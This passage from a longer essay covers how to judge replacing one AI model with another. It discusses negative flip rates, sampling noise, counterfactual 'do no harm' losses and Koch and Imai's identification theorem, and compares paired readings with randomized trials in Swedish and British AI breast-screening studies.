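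Developers can also train the new model to avoid new failures. Yan and colleagues did this by making it imitate the old model, with extra weight on cases that the old model got right. For two image classifiers of the same design, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the new model's error rate stayed at about 30%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller reduction, from 9.2% to 6.1%, in the harder case where the new model also had to learn new categories.

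### Two runs of the same model also differ

If models sample their outputs at random, some apparent new failures are due to chance. Suppose A has a 6% chance of failing on each prompt. A second run of A on the same 1,000 prompts will fail on about 56 that the first run handled correctly (0.94 × 0.06), which is more than the 50 new failures in table 2. If B has a 5% chance of failing on each prompt, replacing A with B gives about 47 new failures. Someone who looked only at that number might call B incompatible, even though B is less likely than A to fail on any given prompt.

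This objection is right about counts from single runs. The remedy is a same-model baseline, which means running A twice and comparing the flips between its two runs with the flips from A to B. The baseline can be large. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) gave ten models the same particle-physics software tasks five times under identical settings, and 49 of 280 combinations of model and task changed between pass and fail at least once. The two reports on Claude Opus 4.6 may show the same kind of noise. Both report that mini-SWE-agent solved 76.8% of tasks with Opus 4.5, but one reports a gain of 0.8 points with Opus 4.6 and the other a loss of 1.2.

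With enough outputs per prompt, a tester can estimate each model's failure probability on each prompt, p for A and q for B. The extra cost k should then apply to the average rise in failure probability, which is the mean of max(q − p, 0) across prompts, because people can't have learned to rely on A where it already failed as often as B does. This average is zero in the example above. Estimation errors push it upward, so the tester should also calculate it for two batches of A's own outputs to see how large it gets from error alone.

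Repeated sampling shows that many flips are real. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, drew ten answers from each model version to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Qwen3 did reliably worse than Qwen2.5 on 12.7% of the questions and reliably better on 15.3%. Among the questions that changed, the median shift was nine answers out of ten, far too large to be sampling noise. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the paper's counts are inconsistent, and the newer version did worse on either 10.3% or 13.5% of the questions.

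Cacioli also reports that the number of questions on which Qwen got worse, 254, was below a chance threshold of 299. The test seems to swap the two versions' labels at random, which can reverse each change but doesn't alter its size. If 560 changed questions split like coin tosses, Qwen would get worse on more than about 299 of them one time in twenty. The result therefore suggests only that Qwen didn't get worse on more questions than it improved on, not that the changes were noise.

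Comparing one answer per model version can flag unreliable changes and miss reliable ones. For Llama, this method flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them showed no reliable change across the ten samples. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Sheng and Lu's flip rates come from one run per model, so they probably contain both kinds of error.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) drew 50 outputs per question to study upgrades of leading commercial models. All nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark had both reliable improvements and reliable regressions. On an instruction-following test, the latest upgrade lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 under looser scoring. People reading the answers might hardly notice such a change, but it could break a program that expects an exact format.

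Retraining can cause new failures even without random sampling. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would cause new failures on about 5.2% of them. When Xie and colleagues changed only the random seed used to train a language model, the rate of new failures averaged 4.3% over seven tasks, ranging from about 2% to 11%. Each model gives the same answer every time, so a new failure would recur whenever a user repeated the input. These figures are a baseline for the effect of retraining alone, whereas rerunning one model measures only the noise in its outputs.

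### When people learn the new model's mistakes

Another objection is that k is temporary. In Bansal and colleagues' game, scores dropped after the incompatible update, then leveled off as workers learned the new pattern. A one-time loss can be worth accepting for a permanent improvement.

To see how much this matters, suppose that new failures carry the extra cost only during the first M prompts after the switch. If the switch doesn't pay from the start, it pays after

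M × (k/c) × n/(a − b)

prompts. Under table 2, with k equal to c and an adjustment period of 10,000 prompts, the company breaks even after 50,000 prompts. A service that handles a million prompts a year would recover the cost within weeks, though the original rule, which treats k as permanent, says to keep A. An office with 40,000 prompts a year that has to change models every 12 months would never recover it, because each replacement starts a new adjustment period.

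The length of that period depends on feedback. Workers in the game saw the result of every choice immediately. The doctor may have to wait a month to find out whether a patient returns to the hospital, and may never connect a bad decision to a software update. Programs don't adapt until someone changes the code, and *When the Model Retires* found that failures after a migration were often quiet. An average is also a poor guide if one new failure during the adjustment could cause irreversible harm. In that case, before switching, the company should look at the individual prompts on which only B fails, however soon B's benefits would make up for its new failures on average.

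## Bail decisions: when the loss depends on what the other choice would have done

If a company counts new failures as worse than others, its loss from choosing B depends partly on what A would have done. Bail decisions can involve a similar loss. When a judge jails someone until trial and no crime follows, the decision may have prevented a crime, or it may have jailed someone who wouldn't have committed one anyway. Koch and Imai (2026) use this example in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* to work out which losses of this kind people can estimate when they see the result of only one choice in each case.

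### Three options and one observed result

In the example, a judge can release an arrestee, release them under supervision (with an electronic tag, for instance) or detain them until trial. Each person has a potential outcome for each option, which is whether they would commit a crime if the judge chose it. Koch and Imai assume that detention always prevents crime, which leaves four types of people. The share of each type comes from their numerical illustration.

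| Type of person | Share | If released | If supervised | If detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never commits a crime | 20% | no crime | no crime | no crime |
| only if released | 25% | crime | no crime | no crime |
| only if supervised | 20% | no crime | crime | no crime |
| unless detained | 35% | crime | crime | no crime |

Each person gets only one option, so the judge sees one potential outcome and has to guess the others. A released person who commits a crime might or might not have done so under supervision. If a court assigned the options at random, it would learn that 60% of released people and 55% of supervised people commit a crime. Many other mixes of types would produce the same two rates, just as many joint tables fit the failure rates of A and B.

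Suppose a crime counts as a loss of 1, supervision as 0.03 and detention as 0.3. The expected loss is then 0.60 for release, 0.58 for supervision and 0.30 for detention, so the judge should detain everyone. This is an ordinary loss because it depends only on the chosen option and its result. It leaves out the harm of jailing people who would not have committed a crime if released.

To include that harm, Koch and Imai add a penalty to the loss for each more lenient option that would also have led to no crime. Suppose the penalty is r if the judge detains the person and r/10 if the judge supervises them. Since 40% of people would commit no crime if released and 45% would commit none if supervised, the expected losses are 0.60 for release, 0.58 + 0.04r for supervision and 0.30 + 0.85r for detention. Detention is best if r is below about 0.35, supervision is best from there to 0.5, and release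 is best above 0.5. This loss is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened under options the judge didn't choose, but the judge can still calculate its expected value from the separate crime rates.

That changes if the judge also wants to avoid harming the public. Suppose the judge incurs a penalty p for releasing someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, and the same penalty for supervising someone who then commits a crime that they wouldn't have committed if released. The judge now needs to know how many people are of each type. With r = 0.5 and p = 0.4, the best decision differs between two populations with identical crime rates.

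| Expected loss | Release | Supervise | Detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% offend only if released, 20% only if supervised | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| 45% offend only if released, 40% only if supervised | 0.780 | 0.760 | 0.725 |

The judge should supervise people in the first population and detain them in the second, but no experiment on separate groups can distinguish the two populations. Supervision beats release by 0.02 in both populations because the penalties are equal, so the comparison depends only on the difference between the two crime rates. The mix of types affects only the comparison with detention.

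### The identification theorem

The loss with r alone is additive, and adding p makes it non-additive. Write yⱼ for the result a person would have under option j. A loss is additive if the loss from choosing option d has the form

ℓ(d; y₁, …, yₘ) = h(y₁, …, yₘ) + Σⱼ gⱼ(d, yⱼ).

Each g term can depend on the choice, but on only one of the potential results. The term h can combine the results in any way, but it adds the same amount whichever option the judge picks, so it never affects which option is best.

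Koch and Imai's theorem requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the option someone got was unrelated to their potential outcomes, as if assigned at random, and that every option had some chance of being used. Ordinary court records may not meet these requirements, because judges tend to detain people they consider dangerous, sometimes for reasons the records leave out.

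Under this condition, the theorem says that data from separate groups determine the difference in expected loss between any two decision rules, whatever the population, if and only if the loss is additive. (To determine the expected loss itself, and not just the difference, the loss must also have a form without h.)

Additivity is enough because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The average of gⱼ(d, yⱼ) depends only on how often each result occurs under option j, which can be learned from the group that got option j. The average of h remains unknown, but it cancels when the judge subtracts one expected loss from another.

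Two hypothetical populations show why additivity is necessary. In the first, half the people would commit a crime whether released or supervised, and the rest would commit none either way. In the second, half would commit a crime only if released and half only if supervised. Both populations have a 50% crime rate under each option, so they produce the same data.

Write Δ(x, y) for the extra loss from supervising someone instead of releasing them, where x is 1 if they would commit a crime when released and y is 1 if they would commit one when supervised. If the data determine the difference in expected loss, it has to be the same in both populations, and therefore

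Δ(0, 0) + Δ(1, 1) = Δ(1, 0) + Δ(0, 1).

Any three of these values then fix the fourth, which gives

Δ(x, y) = Δ(0, 0) + x[Δ(1, 0) − Δ(0, 0)] + y[Δ(0, 1) − Δ(0, 0)].

This formula has a term in x and a term in y, but none in x times y. The loss from supervision is the loss from release plus Δ, so the loss from release can serve as h, and the whole loss is additive. Koch and Imai use linear algebra to extend the argument to any finite number of options and grades of outcome.

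The theorem covers all populations at once. For a particular population, separate rates can still be enough to choose the better option under a non-additive loss, for instance when one option's result is certain or when the same option is best for every mix of types that fits the data.

### When a counterfactual loss changes the choice

With only two options, every additive loss ranks them in the same order as some ordinary loss. Suppose a company pays $1 for each failure and also counts 50 cents of regret whenever the model it didn't choose would have succeeded. In the running example, choosing A costs $60 + $475 = $535 per 1,000 prompts, and choosing B costs $50 + $470 = $520. The company would find the same $15 gap if it ignored the model it didn't choose and charged $1.50 per failure.

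This works because a success by A adds 50 cents to the cost of choosing B, which has the same effect on the comparison as taking 50 cents off the cost of choosing A. In general, the equivalent ordinary loss for option d is g_d(d, y_d) − g_d(e, y_d), where e is the other option. Both losses always rank the two options the same way by expected loss. They can lead to different choices when the goal is to minimize the worst expected loss over several possible populations, because the average of h may differ between populations.

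With three or more options, an additive loss can produce choices that no ordinary loss would. Take the judge's loss with r = 0.4 and no penalty p. Supervision has an expected loss of 0.596 and detention 0.64, so supervision is better. Now suppose the share of people who would commit no crime if released falls from 40% to 10%, while the results of supervision and detention stay the same. Supervision then has an expected loss of 0.584 and detention 0.52, so detention is better. Under an ordinary loss, the ranking of supervision and detention couldn't change, because neither option's own results have changed. Koch and Imai say the counterfactual loss accounts for how difficult a decision is, since a good result earns less credit when other options would also have achieved it.

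Non-additive losses also become manageable if outcomes are pass or fail and the options can be ordered so that moving up the order never makes anyone worse off. In the bail example, this would mean supervision never leads anyone to commit a crime they wouldn't have committed if released. Nobody would then belong to the "only if supervised" type, and crime rates of 60% if released and 55% if supervised would fit just one mix of people, with 40% who never commit a crime, 5% who do so only if released and 55% who do so unless detained. Koch and Imai prove that every counterfactual loss is additive under this assumption, for any number of options. Data from separate groups can refute the assumption by showing a higher crime rate under a stricter option, but can never confirm it.

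### Two AI models and a "do no harm" loss

Koch and Imai write about doctors and judges, but their theorem also applies to language models if prompts take the place of people and models take the place of the judge's options. The potential outcomes are then A's result and B's result on the same prompt. If each model gets its own random sample from the same prompt distribution, which model answers which prompt is random, so the theorem's condition holds. Separate evaluation therefore determines the difference in expected loss for every possible joint table if and only if the loss is additive. If it isn't, a tester can run both models on the same prompt, an option the judge doesn't have.

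Every loss would be additive here too if B did no worse than A on any prompt. B would then cause no new failures, so the overlap would equal B's whole failure rate. This assumption is rarely safe, because every model upgrade in the previous section's table caused new failures. Checking it takes a paired test, which gives the tester the joint table anyway.

One non-additive loss comes from the medical rule "first, do no harm". Koch and Imai explain that Ben-Michael and colleagues expressed this rule as a loss in which killing a patient who would have lived without treatment is worse than failing to save one whom treatment would have saved. A company that now uses A could apply the same rule by giving a weight of w to each prompt where B fails and A did not, and a weight of 1 to each failure of A that B fixes, with w greater than 1.

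Before running any tests, a company can check whether its loss is additive by writing down how much switching from A to B would add to that loss in each cell of the joint table.

| Results on a prompt | $1 per failure | Do no harm, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both models fail | 0 | 0 |
| neither fails | 0 | 0 |
| only A fails | −1 | −1 |
| only B fails | +1 | +2 |

The loss is additive if the top two numbers have the same sum as the bottom two, which is the same equation as the one for Δ. The plain loss is additive because both sums are zero. The "do no harm" loss is not, because the bottom two numbers add up to 1 and the top two do not. For larger problems, Koch and Imai turn the check into a set of linear equations that a computer can solve without any data.

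Algebra shows what is missing from the separate rates. Let x be 1 if A fails on a prompt and y be 1 if B fails. The extra loss from switching is

w(1 − x)y − x(1 − y) = wy − x − (w − 1)xy.

Its average over all prompts is wb − a − (w − 1) × overlap, where a and b are the two failure rates. The product xy is 1 only when both models fail, so its average is the overlap, which a and b alone don't determine. If w is 1, the overlap term is zero and the average is b − a.

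This is the earlier switching rule with w = 1 + k/c. In the running example with w = 2, switching lowers the loss per 1,000 prompts by 5 under table 1 (2 × 5 − 15 = −5) and raises it by 40 under table 2 (2 × 50 − 60 = +40), so the company should switch only under table 1.

A company that knows only the two failure rates needs a rule for dealing with the unknown overlap, and sensible rules can disagree. With w = 1.3, switching changes the loss by 5 − 0.3 × (number of joint failures), which can be anything from +5 to −10. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Switching could be worse by at most 5 and keeping A by at most 10, so under this rule the company would switch. If it instead assumed that the models fail independently, it would expect 3 joint failures and a change of +4.1, so it would keep A. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives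 on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object to counterfactual losses partly because the choice of rule is left so much to the analyst. Collecting more separate data doesn't help, but a paired test removes the problem by counting the joint failures. The change is −8.5 under table 1 and +5 under table 2.

### Russian roulette and snakebites

Some statisticians doubt that anyone should use a "do no harm" loss, even with perfect data. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player who has to fire one of two guns. The usual gun kills with probability 1/6 and the alternative with probability 1/7, so the player should obviously switch. But suppose the player counts a life that the switch saves as a gain of 0.5 and a life that it takes as a loss of 1. If the guns are independent, the player would die with the usual gun and live with the alternative in 6 cases out of 42, and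 the reverse would happen in 5 cases out of 42. The expected gain from switching is

0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so the rule tells the player to keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil blame the idea that each player has a fixed fate with each gun. They suggest replacing the fates with survival probabilities, 5/6 and 6/7, before applying the unequal weights. Everyone's chance of survival goes up, so the switch has a positive value of 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

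Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the roulette example with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as in the roulette example, but switching would kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. They accept that a "do no harm" rule can make sense in such a case, and also for a business that would lose existing customers by changing its product, even if it gained slightly more new ones.

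Language models can resemble either example. The earlier case, in which A has a 6% chance of failing on every prompt and B has a 5% chance, is like Russian roulette. If each model were run once per prompt, replacing A with B would appear to cause about 47 new failures and 57 fixes per 1,000 prompts. With w = 2, the rule would therefore favor A, although B is safer on every prompt. As before, the solution is to apply the extra weight only to prompts where switching to B raises the probability of failure. If each model has its own set of prompts on which it always fails, the choice is more like the snakebite.

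In another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and it can choose to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. Each choice determines exactly which customers are lost, but the two groups don't differ in any relevant way, so it could be reasonable to treat the losses as random. Similarly, a model might fail on a fixed but arbitrary-looking set of prompts. If users could never have learned which prompts A handled well, they had no reason to trust it more on those prompts, so another model's failure on one of them may be no worse than a failure on a prompt that A also got wrong.

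### Are such losses rational?

Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish two meanings of harm. A treatment does counterfactual harm if a patient would have done better without it. It does what they call interventionist harm if its expected result, given what the doctor knows about the patient, is worse than the alternative's. They argue that medical ethics often relies on the second meaning. A doctor who chooses either of two treatments with equally good expected results meets the standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other one.

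They also point out that when policymakers maximize a counterfactual utility instead of minimizing deaths, "in general, more people will die". Similarly, a company with w = 2 and table 2 would have 10 more failures per 1,000 prompts if it kept A. The company may decide that keeping A is worth the extra failures, but it should know how many there are.

Their deepest objection is that nobody can observe which patients a treatment saved and which it harmed, so no one can check whether a policy based on those categories worked. This objection is much weaker for language models, because a tester can run both models on the same prompt, repeatedly if their outputs are random.

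In a later exchange, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that people who accept counterfactual definitions of harm and people who reject them will make the same decisions in uncontroversial cases. Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm*, agree that the two approaches match when outcomes are pass or fail and harm and benefit have equal weight, but say they can differ when the weights are unequal. They also show that, with graded outcomes, comparing three treatments in pairs can produce a cycle, a problem that can also occur in head-to-head rankings.

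The main defense comes from Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. Economists often judge whether preferences are rational by four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s for choices between gambles:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
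- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: a small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a strict preference.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they maximize the expected value of some utility function. Gelman and Mikhaeil say that utilities that depend on unrealized outcomes violate the axioms. Koch and colleagues reply that this depends on what counts as an outcome. Under a "do no harm" rule, a patient who died but would have lived on the old drug is a different outcome from a patient who would have died either way. If preferences cover the decision together with all the potential outcomes, the theorem applies, and maximizing an expected counterfactual utility satisfies the axioms. The violations appear only when the realized outcomes are considered alone.

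Koch and colleagues also identify the extra axioms that lead to simpler losses. The loss is ordinary if the decision-maker doesn't care what would have happened under the other options. It is additive if the decision-maker cares how often each option would have succeeded, but not whether the options would have succeeded for the same people. A company with an additive loss therefore doesn't care how many prompts both A and B fail on, as long as each model's failure rate stays the same.

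They apply the same numbers to bail to show that the roulette result isn't always absurd. Suppose 1/6 of arrestees would be arrested again if released and 1/7 if the judge required cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail would prevent a new arrest for 14% of people and cause one for 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harm the state causes could reasonably prefer release. But this example is persuasive partly because, as with the snakebite, we imagine particular people whom bail would push into crime, so it fits Gelman and Mikhaeil's distinction as well as it answers their objection.

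Koch and colleagues make a stronger case against replacing fates with probabilities. Two formulas can give the same results whenever outcomes are certain but different results when they are uncertain. One formula for the "do no harm" rule favors the safer gun, while another gives −1/21 again, and a table of costs for certain outcomes can't determine which to use. They also show that the revised rule violates the independence axiom, even when outcomes include what would have happened. Their version of the rule depends only on which survival probability is higher, whereas Gelman and Mikhaeil use the size of the difference. The criticism applies to both versions because independence requires utility to be linear in the probabilities, and it isn't in either one.

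They add that if each of two options has a single survival probability, the revised rule typically makes the same recommendation as an ordinary loss. The recommendations can differ when a tester applies the rule prompt by prompt. Suppose B raises the failure probability from 0 to 10% on one prompt and lowers it from 15% to 0 on another. An ordinary loss favors B, but the revised rule with w = 2 favors keeping A.

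The axioms show that counterfactual losses can be coherent, but not that a particular loss is a good one. A Russian roulette player who keeps the more dangerous gun to do no harm also satisfies the axioms. Koch and colleagues accept this and say that the decision maker, not the statistician, should choose the utility function.

Whether a company needs a joint table therefore depends on why new failures matter to it. If users rely on A's correct answers and are harmed when those answers change, that harm is part of what happens after the switch. The company could measure it without a joint table by moving a random half of its users to B and comparing the total harm in the two groups. If the company instead objects to causing new failures on principle, because it feels more responsible for harm that results from its own decision, it needs to know how many new failures the switch causes. The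 trial doesn't measure that, so the company needs both models' results on the same prompts.

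## Breast screening with AI: reading the same images or comparing two groups of women

A hospital that wants to use AI in breast screening can have the AI and its radiologists read the same mammograms (breast X-rays), which gives a joint table of their readings. To learn what happens to women afterwards, it needs a randomized trial with separate groups of women. Researchers in Sweden have done both kinds of study.

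Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, which may include a biopsy. Radiologists are scarce, so hospitals would like AI to do some of the reading.

### Three readings of every mammogram

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system read each woman's images without seeing one another's readings. If any of the three flagged the images, they went to discussion. The researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

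They had chosen the AI system using an earlier paired test. In 2020 Salim, Dembrower and others ran three commercial systems on the same images from Karolinska University Hospital, and Lunit's Insight MMG did best. Separate samples could also have shown which system was most accurate, but the team needed AI and radiologist readings of the same examinations to decide how high the system's abnormality score should be before it flags an examination. They used 6,625 older examinations to find the threshold at which the AI and one radiologist would together detect 2% more cancers than two radiologists. That threshold depends on which cancers the radiologists miss, so the team could not have set it from the AI's results alone.

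| Readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

On its own, the AI found slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists, but the AI and one radiologist together found more (261 versus 250). All three readers together found 269. The AI was therefore the only reader to flag 19 cancers (269 − 250), and the second radiologist was the only one to flag 8 (269 − 261). Replacing the second radiologist with the AI finds 19 cancers that the two radiologists missed, but misses 8 that they found.

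McNemar's test gives z = (19 − 8) / √(19 + 8) = 2.12 and a p-value of about 0.03. (The paper gives 0.017, which matches a one-sided test, although its methods section specifies a two-sided test. The difference is significant either way.) If the 261 and 250 cancers had come from two separate groups of this size, z would have been about 0.5. Two separate groups would have needed about a million women each to match the precision of the paired study.

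The same subtractions give most of a joint table for the AI and the two radiologists.

| Who flagged the images | Cancer diagnosed | No cancer diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| the AI and at least one radiologist | 227 | 1,037 |
| only the AI | 19 | 1,879 |
| only radiologists | 23 | 2,817 |

The AI and the radiologists agreed on 84% of the cancers but only 18% of the false alarms, so the AI and one radiologist sent 21% more women to the discussion than two radiologists did. Most of the extra flags were dismissed in the discussion, and recalls fell by 4%.

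The table has no row for the 49,579 women whom nobody flagged, because the hospital didn't test them further and some may have had cancer. So Dembrower and colleagues couldn't calculate what share of all cancers each combination of readers found. They could still compare the combinations, because a cancer that every reader missed counts as a miss for every combination.

After discussing the flagged images, radiologists recalled 61% of women flagged by both the AI and a radiologist, 30% of those flagged only by radiologists, and 5% of those flagged only by the AI (87 of 1,898). Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists were more willing to dismiss an AI flag when they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had cancer, compared with 3% of those recalled on radiologists' flags alone. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD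 Trial*, a later paper on the same study by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, also reports that cancer was more common among recalled women when the AI had flagged the images than when a radiologist had. This may be partly because radiologists acted on only the most convincing AI flags. If some of the 1,811 women who were flagged only by the AI and not recalled had cancer, the study understates how many cancers the AI could find.

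### Cancers that appear after an all-clear

Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. ScreenTrustCAD acknowledges that it can't compare reading strategies on this measure.

Doctors recalled 19 women whose images only the AI had flagged, and found cancer in each. If only the two radiologists had read the images, these women would have gone home. Each cancer might then have caused symptoms within months, been found at the next screening, or never caused trouble. Nobody can find out which, because the diagnosis has already changed what happens to each woman. Likewise, for the 8 women whose cancer only the second radiologist flagged, nobody can find out what would have happened if that radiologist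 had not read their images.

We can still put limits on the answer. If the discussion would have made the same decision about each woman whether a radiologist or the AI had flagged her, replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have changed the outcome only for these 27 women. It could have prevented up to 19 interval cancers or caused up to 8, a change of between −0.34 and +0.14 per 1,000 women. More data of the same kind would not make these limits converge, as with the overlap of two models' failures.

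The MASAI trial avoided the problem by randomly assigning 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard reading. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the radiologists' reactions to it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the underlying counts.

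| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did. They didn't show that it lowers the rate, despite the newspaper's headline. The group also had fewer interval cancers of the generally more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, but that difference could also be due to chance.

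The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, because sensitivity goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if none of them would have become interval cancers. If the AI-supported group had had 93 interval cancers instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain comes from the extra detections alone.

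Screening found 76 more cancers with AI support, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Apart from chance, the remaining 65 should be cancers that standard reading would have caught at a later screening or that would never have come to light. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the more hopeful view that AI support found cancers earlier, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next round of screening would be a good test, because if that view is right, the women who had AI support should have fewer cancers left to find.

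Using separate groups also made MASAI much less precise than ScreenTrustCAD. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that MASAI's interim analysis of 80,033 women found 20% more cancers with AI support, with a p-value of 0.052. ScreenTrustCAD had fewer women but could detect an increase of 4%.

Even a much larger trial wouldn't show how many women AI support helped and how many it harmed. In groups of this size, a fall from 93 interval cancers to 82 could mean that AI support prevented 11 and caused none, or that it prevented all 93 and caused 82 others. The identification theorem shows that the two rates are enough for a health service with an additive loss. A service that considers it worse to cause an interval cancer than to fail to prevent one would need to know how many of each there were, and it couldn't learn this from either design.

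### Running AI on old mammograms

MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its final results in January 2026. Researchers can get answers sooner by running AI on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses they already know. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) did this for 429 women who had developed interval cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, and the system detected 25% of the interval cancers.

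This doesn't mean the system would have prevented a quarter of them. A flag helps only if radiologists act on it and further tests find the tumor. Interval cancers are by definition cancers that the original screening didn't catch, so a test set of only these cancers has the same bias as one made from an old model's failures. It can show which additional cancers the AI would detect, but not whether the AI would miss cancers that screening caught. The Google study also counted the cancers that screening had found. Of all cancers found over 39 months of follow-up, the AI detected 54.1% and the first radiologist 43.7%, but the AI correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% compared with 95.2%).

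Comparisons on stored images can also favor the radiologists. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) compared three AI systems with the radiologists who had originally read the images, and varied how long after the examination a diagnosis still counted. The radiologists had found 93% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months but only 54% of those diagnosed within 36 months. Most cancers known within the first year were found because the radiologists recalled the women. If only the AI would have flagged a cancer, nobody looked for it, so the AI's correct flag counts as a false alarm. The radiologists outperformed all three systems when follow-up was short but were about level with them at 36 months, even though the readings being compared were the same.

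Rereading old images is more useful for checking a software update, since a hospital can't run a new trial for every version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with the newer version 2.1. The update raised the share of screen-detected cancers that got the highest risk score from 87.1% to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers that got this score hardly changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. The new version improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding, so a hospital shouldn't assume that it would prevent more interval cancers.

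### From graded answers to what happens to users

Testing two language models on the same prompts likewise gives a joint table of graded outputs, but it doesn't show what each answer would have led a user to do. A tester can run both models on a question about chest pain, but the person who asked decides only once whether to go to the hospital that night. Showing the person both answers doesn't solve this, because someone who can compare two answers may act differently from someone who sees only one.

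Grades are a good substitute for consequences if answers with the same grade do about the same harm whichever model wrote them. The company can then assign a loss to each grade and calculate the expected loss as before. But suppose A fails on 6% of prompts and users notice 80% of its mistakes, while B fails on 5% and users notice only 60% because its wrong answers sound more convincing. Users then act on a mistake in 1.2% of prompts with A and 2.0% with B. B does more harm even though it fails less often, and a table of correct and incorrect answers wouldn't show this. ScreenTrustCAD had a similar problem, since a flag from the AI alone was much less likely to lead to a recall than a flag from a radiologist alone.

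This is hardly a concern for some tasks. When a program checks a mathematical proof, or a database accepts or rejects a record, the grade is most of the consequence. When a coding agent works in a copy of a project, the tester can restore the copy to its original state and have a second agent attempt the same task. The tester then sees the consequences of both agents' choices, at least those inside the copy.

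A randomized comparison is necessary when the result depends on how people respond over time and nobody knows whether they will respond to both models in the same way. For example, the result may depend on whether students remember what a tutoring model taught them, or whether doctors stop checking a model's advice. The company should usually assign each person to one model for the whole trial, because habits formed with one model would affect how the person uses the other. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, call randomized trials the gold standard for showing that an intervention is safe and effective, but note that researchers rarely run them for diagnostic tests.

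One reason is that, at MASAI's rates, a trial would need about 570,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% fall in interval cancers. Britain's EDITH, the largest trial so far, began inviting women in 2026 and is planned to include 660,000, according to dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer*. One of its three groups gets standard reading, and the other two get AI-assisted reading. British women have three years between screenings, which gives interval cancers more time to appear, but a reduction as small as 12% could still be hard to confirm.

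The EDITH trial combines the two designs. Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick says in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that researchers had already tested four AI systems for accuracy. The trial will randomize whole clinic days, and its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, also lists a test accuracy study within the trial.

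A trial can be much smaller if it randomizes only the cases where the choice matters. The Swedish trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* randomized only women with high AI scores whose mammograms radiologists had cleared.

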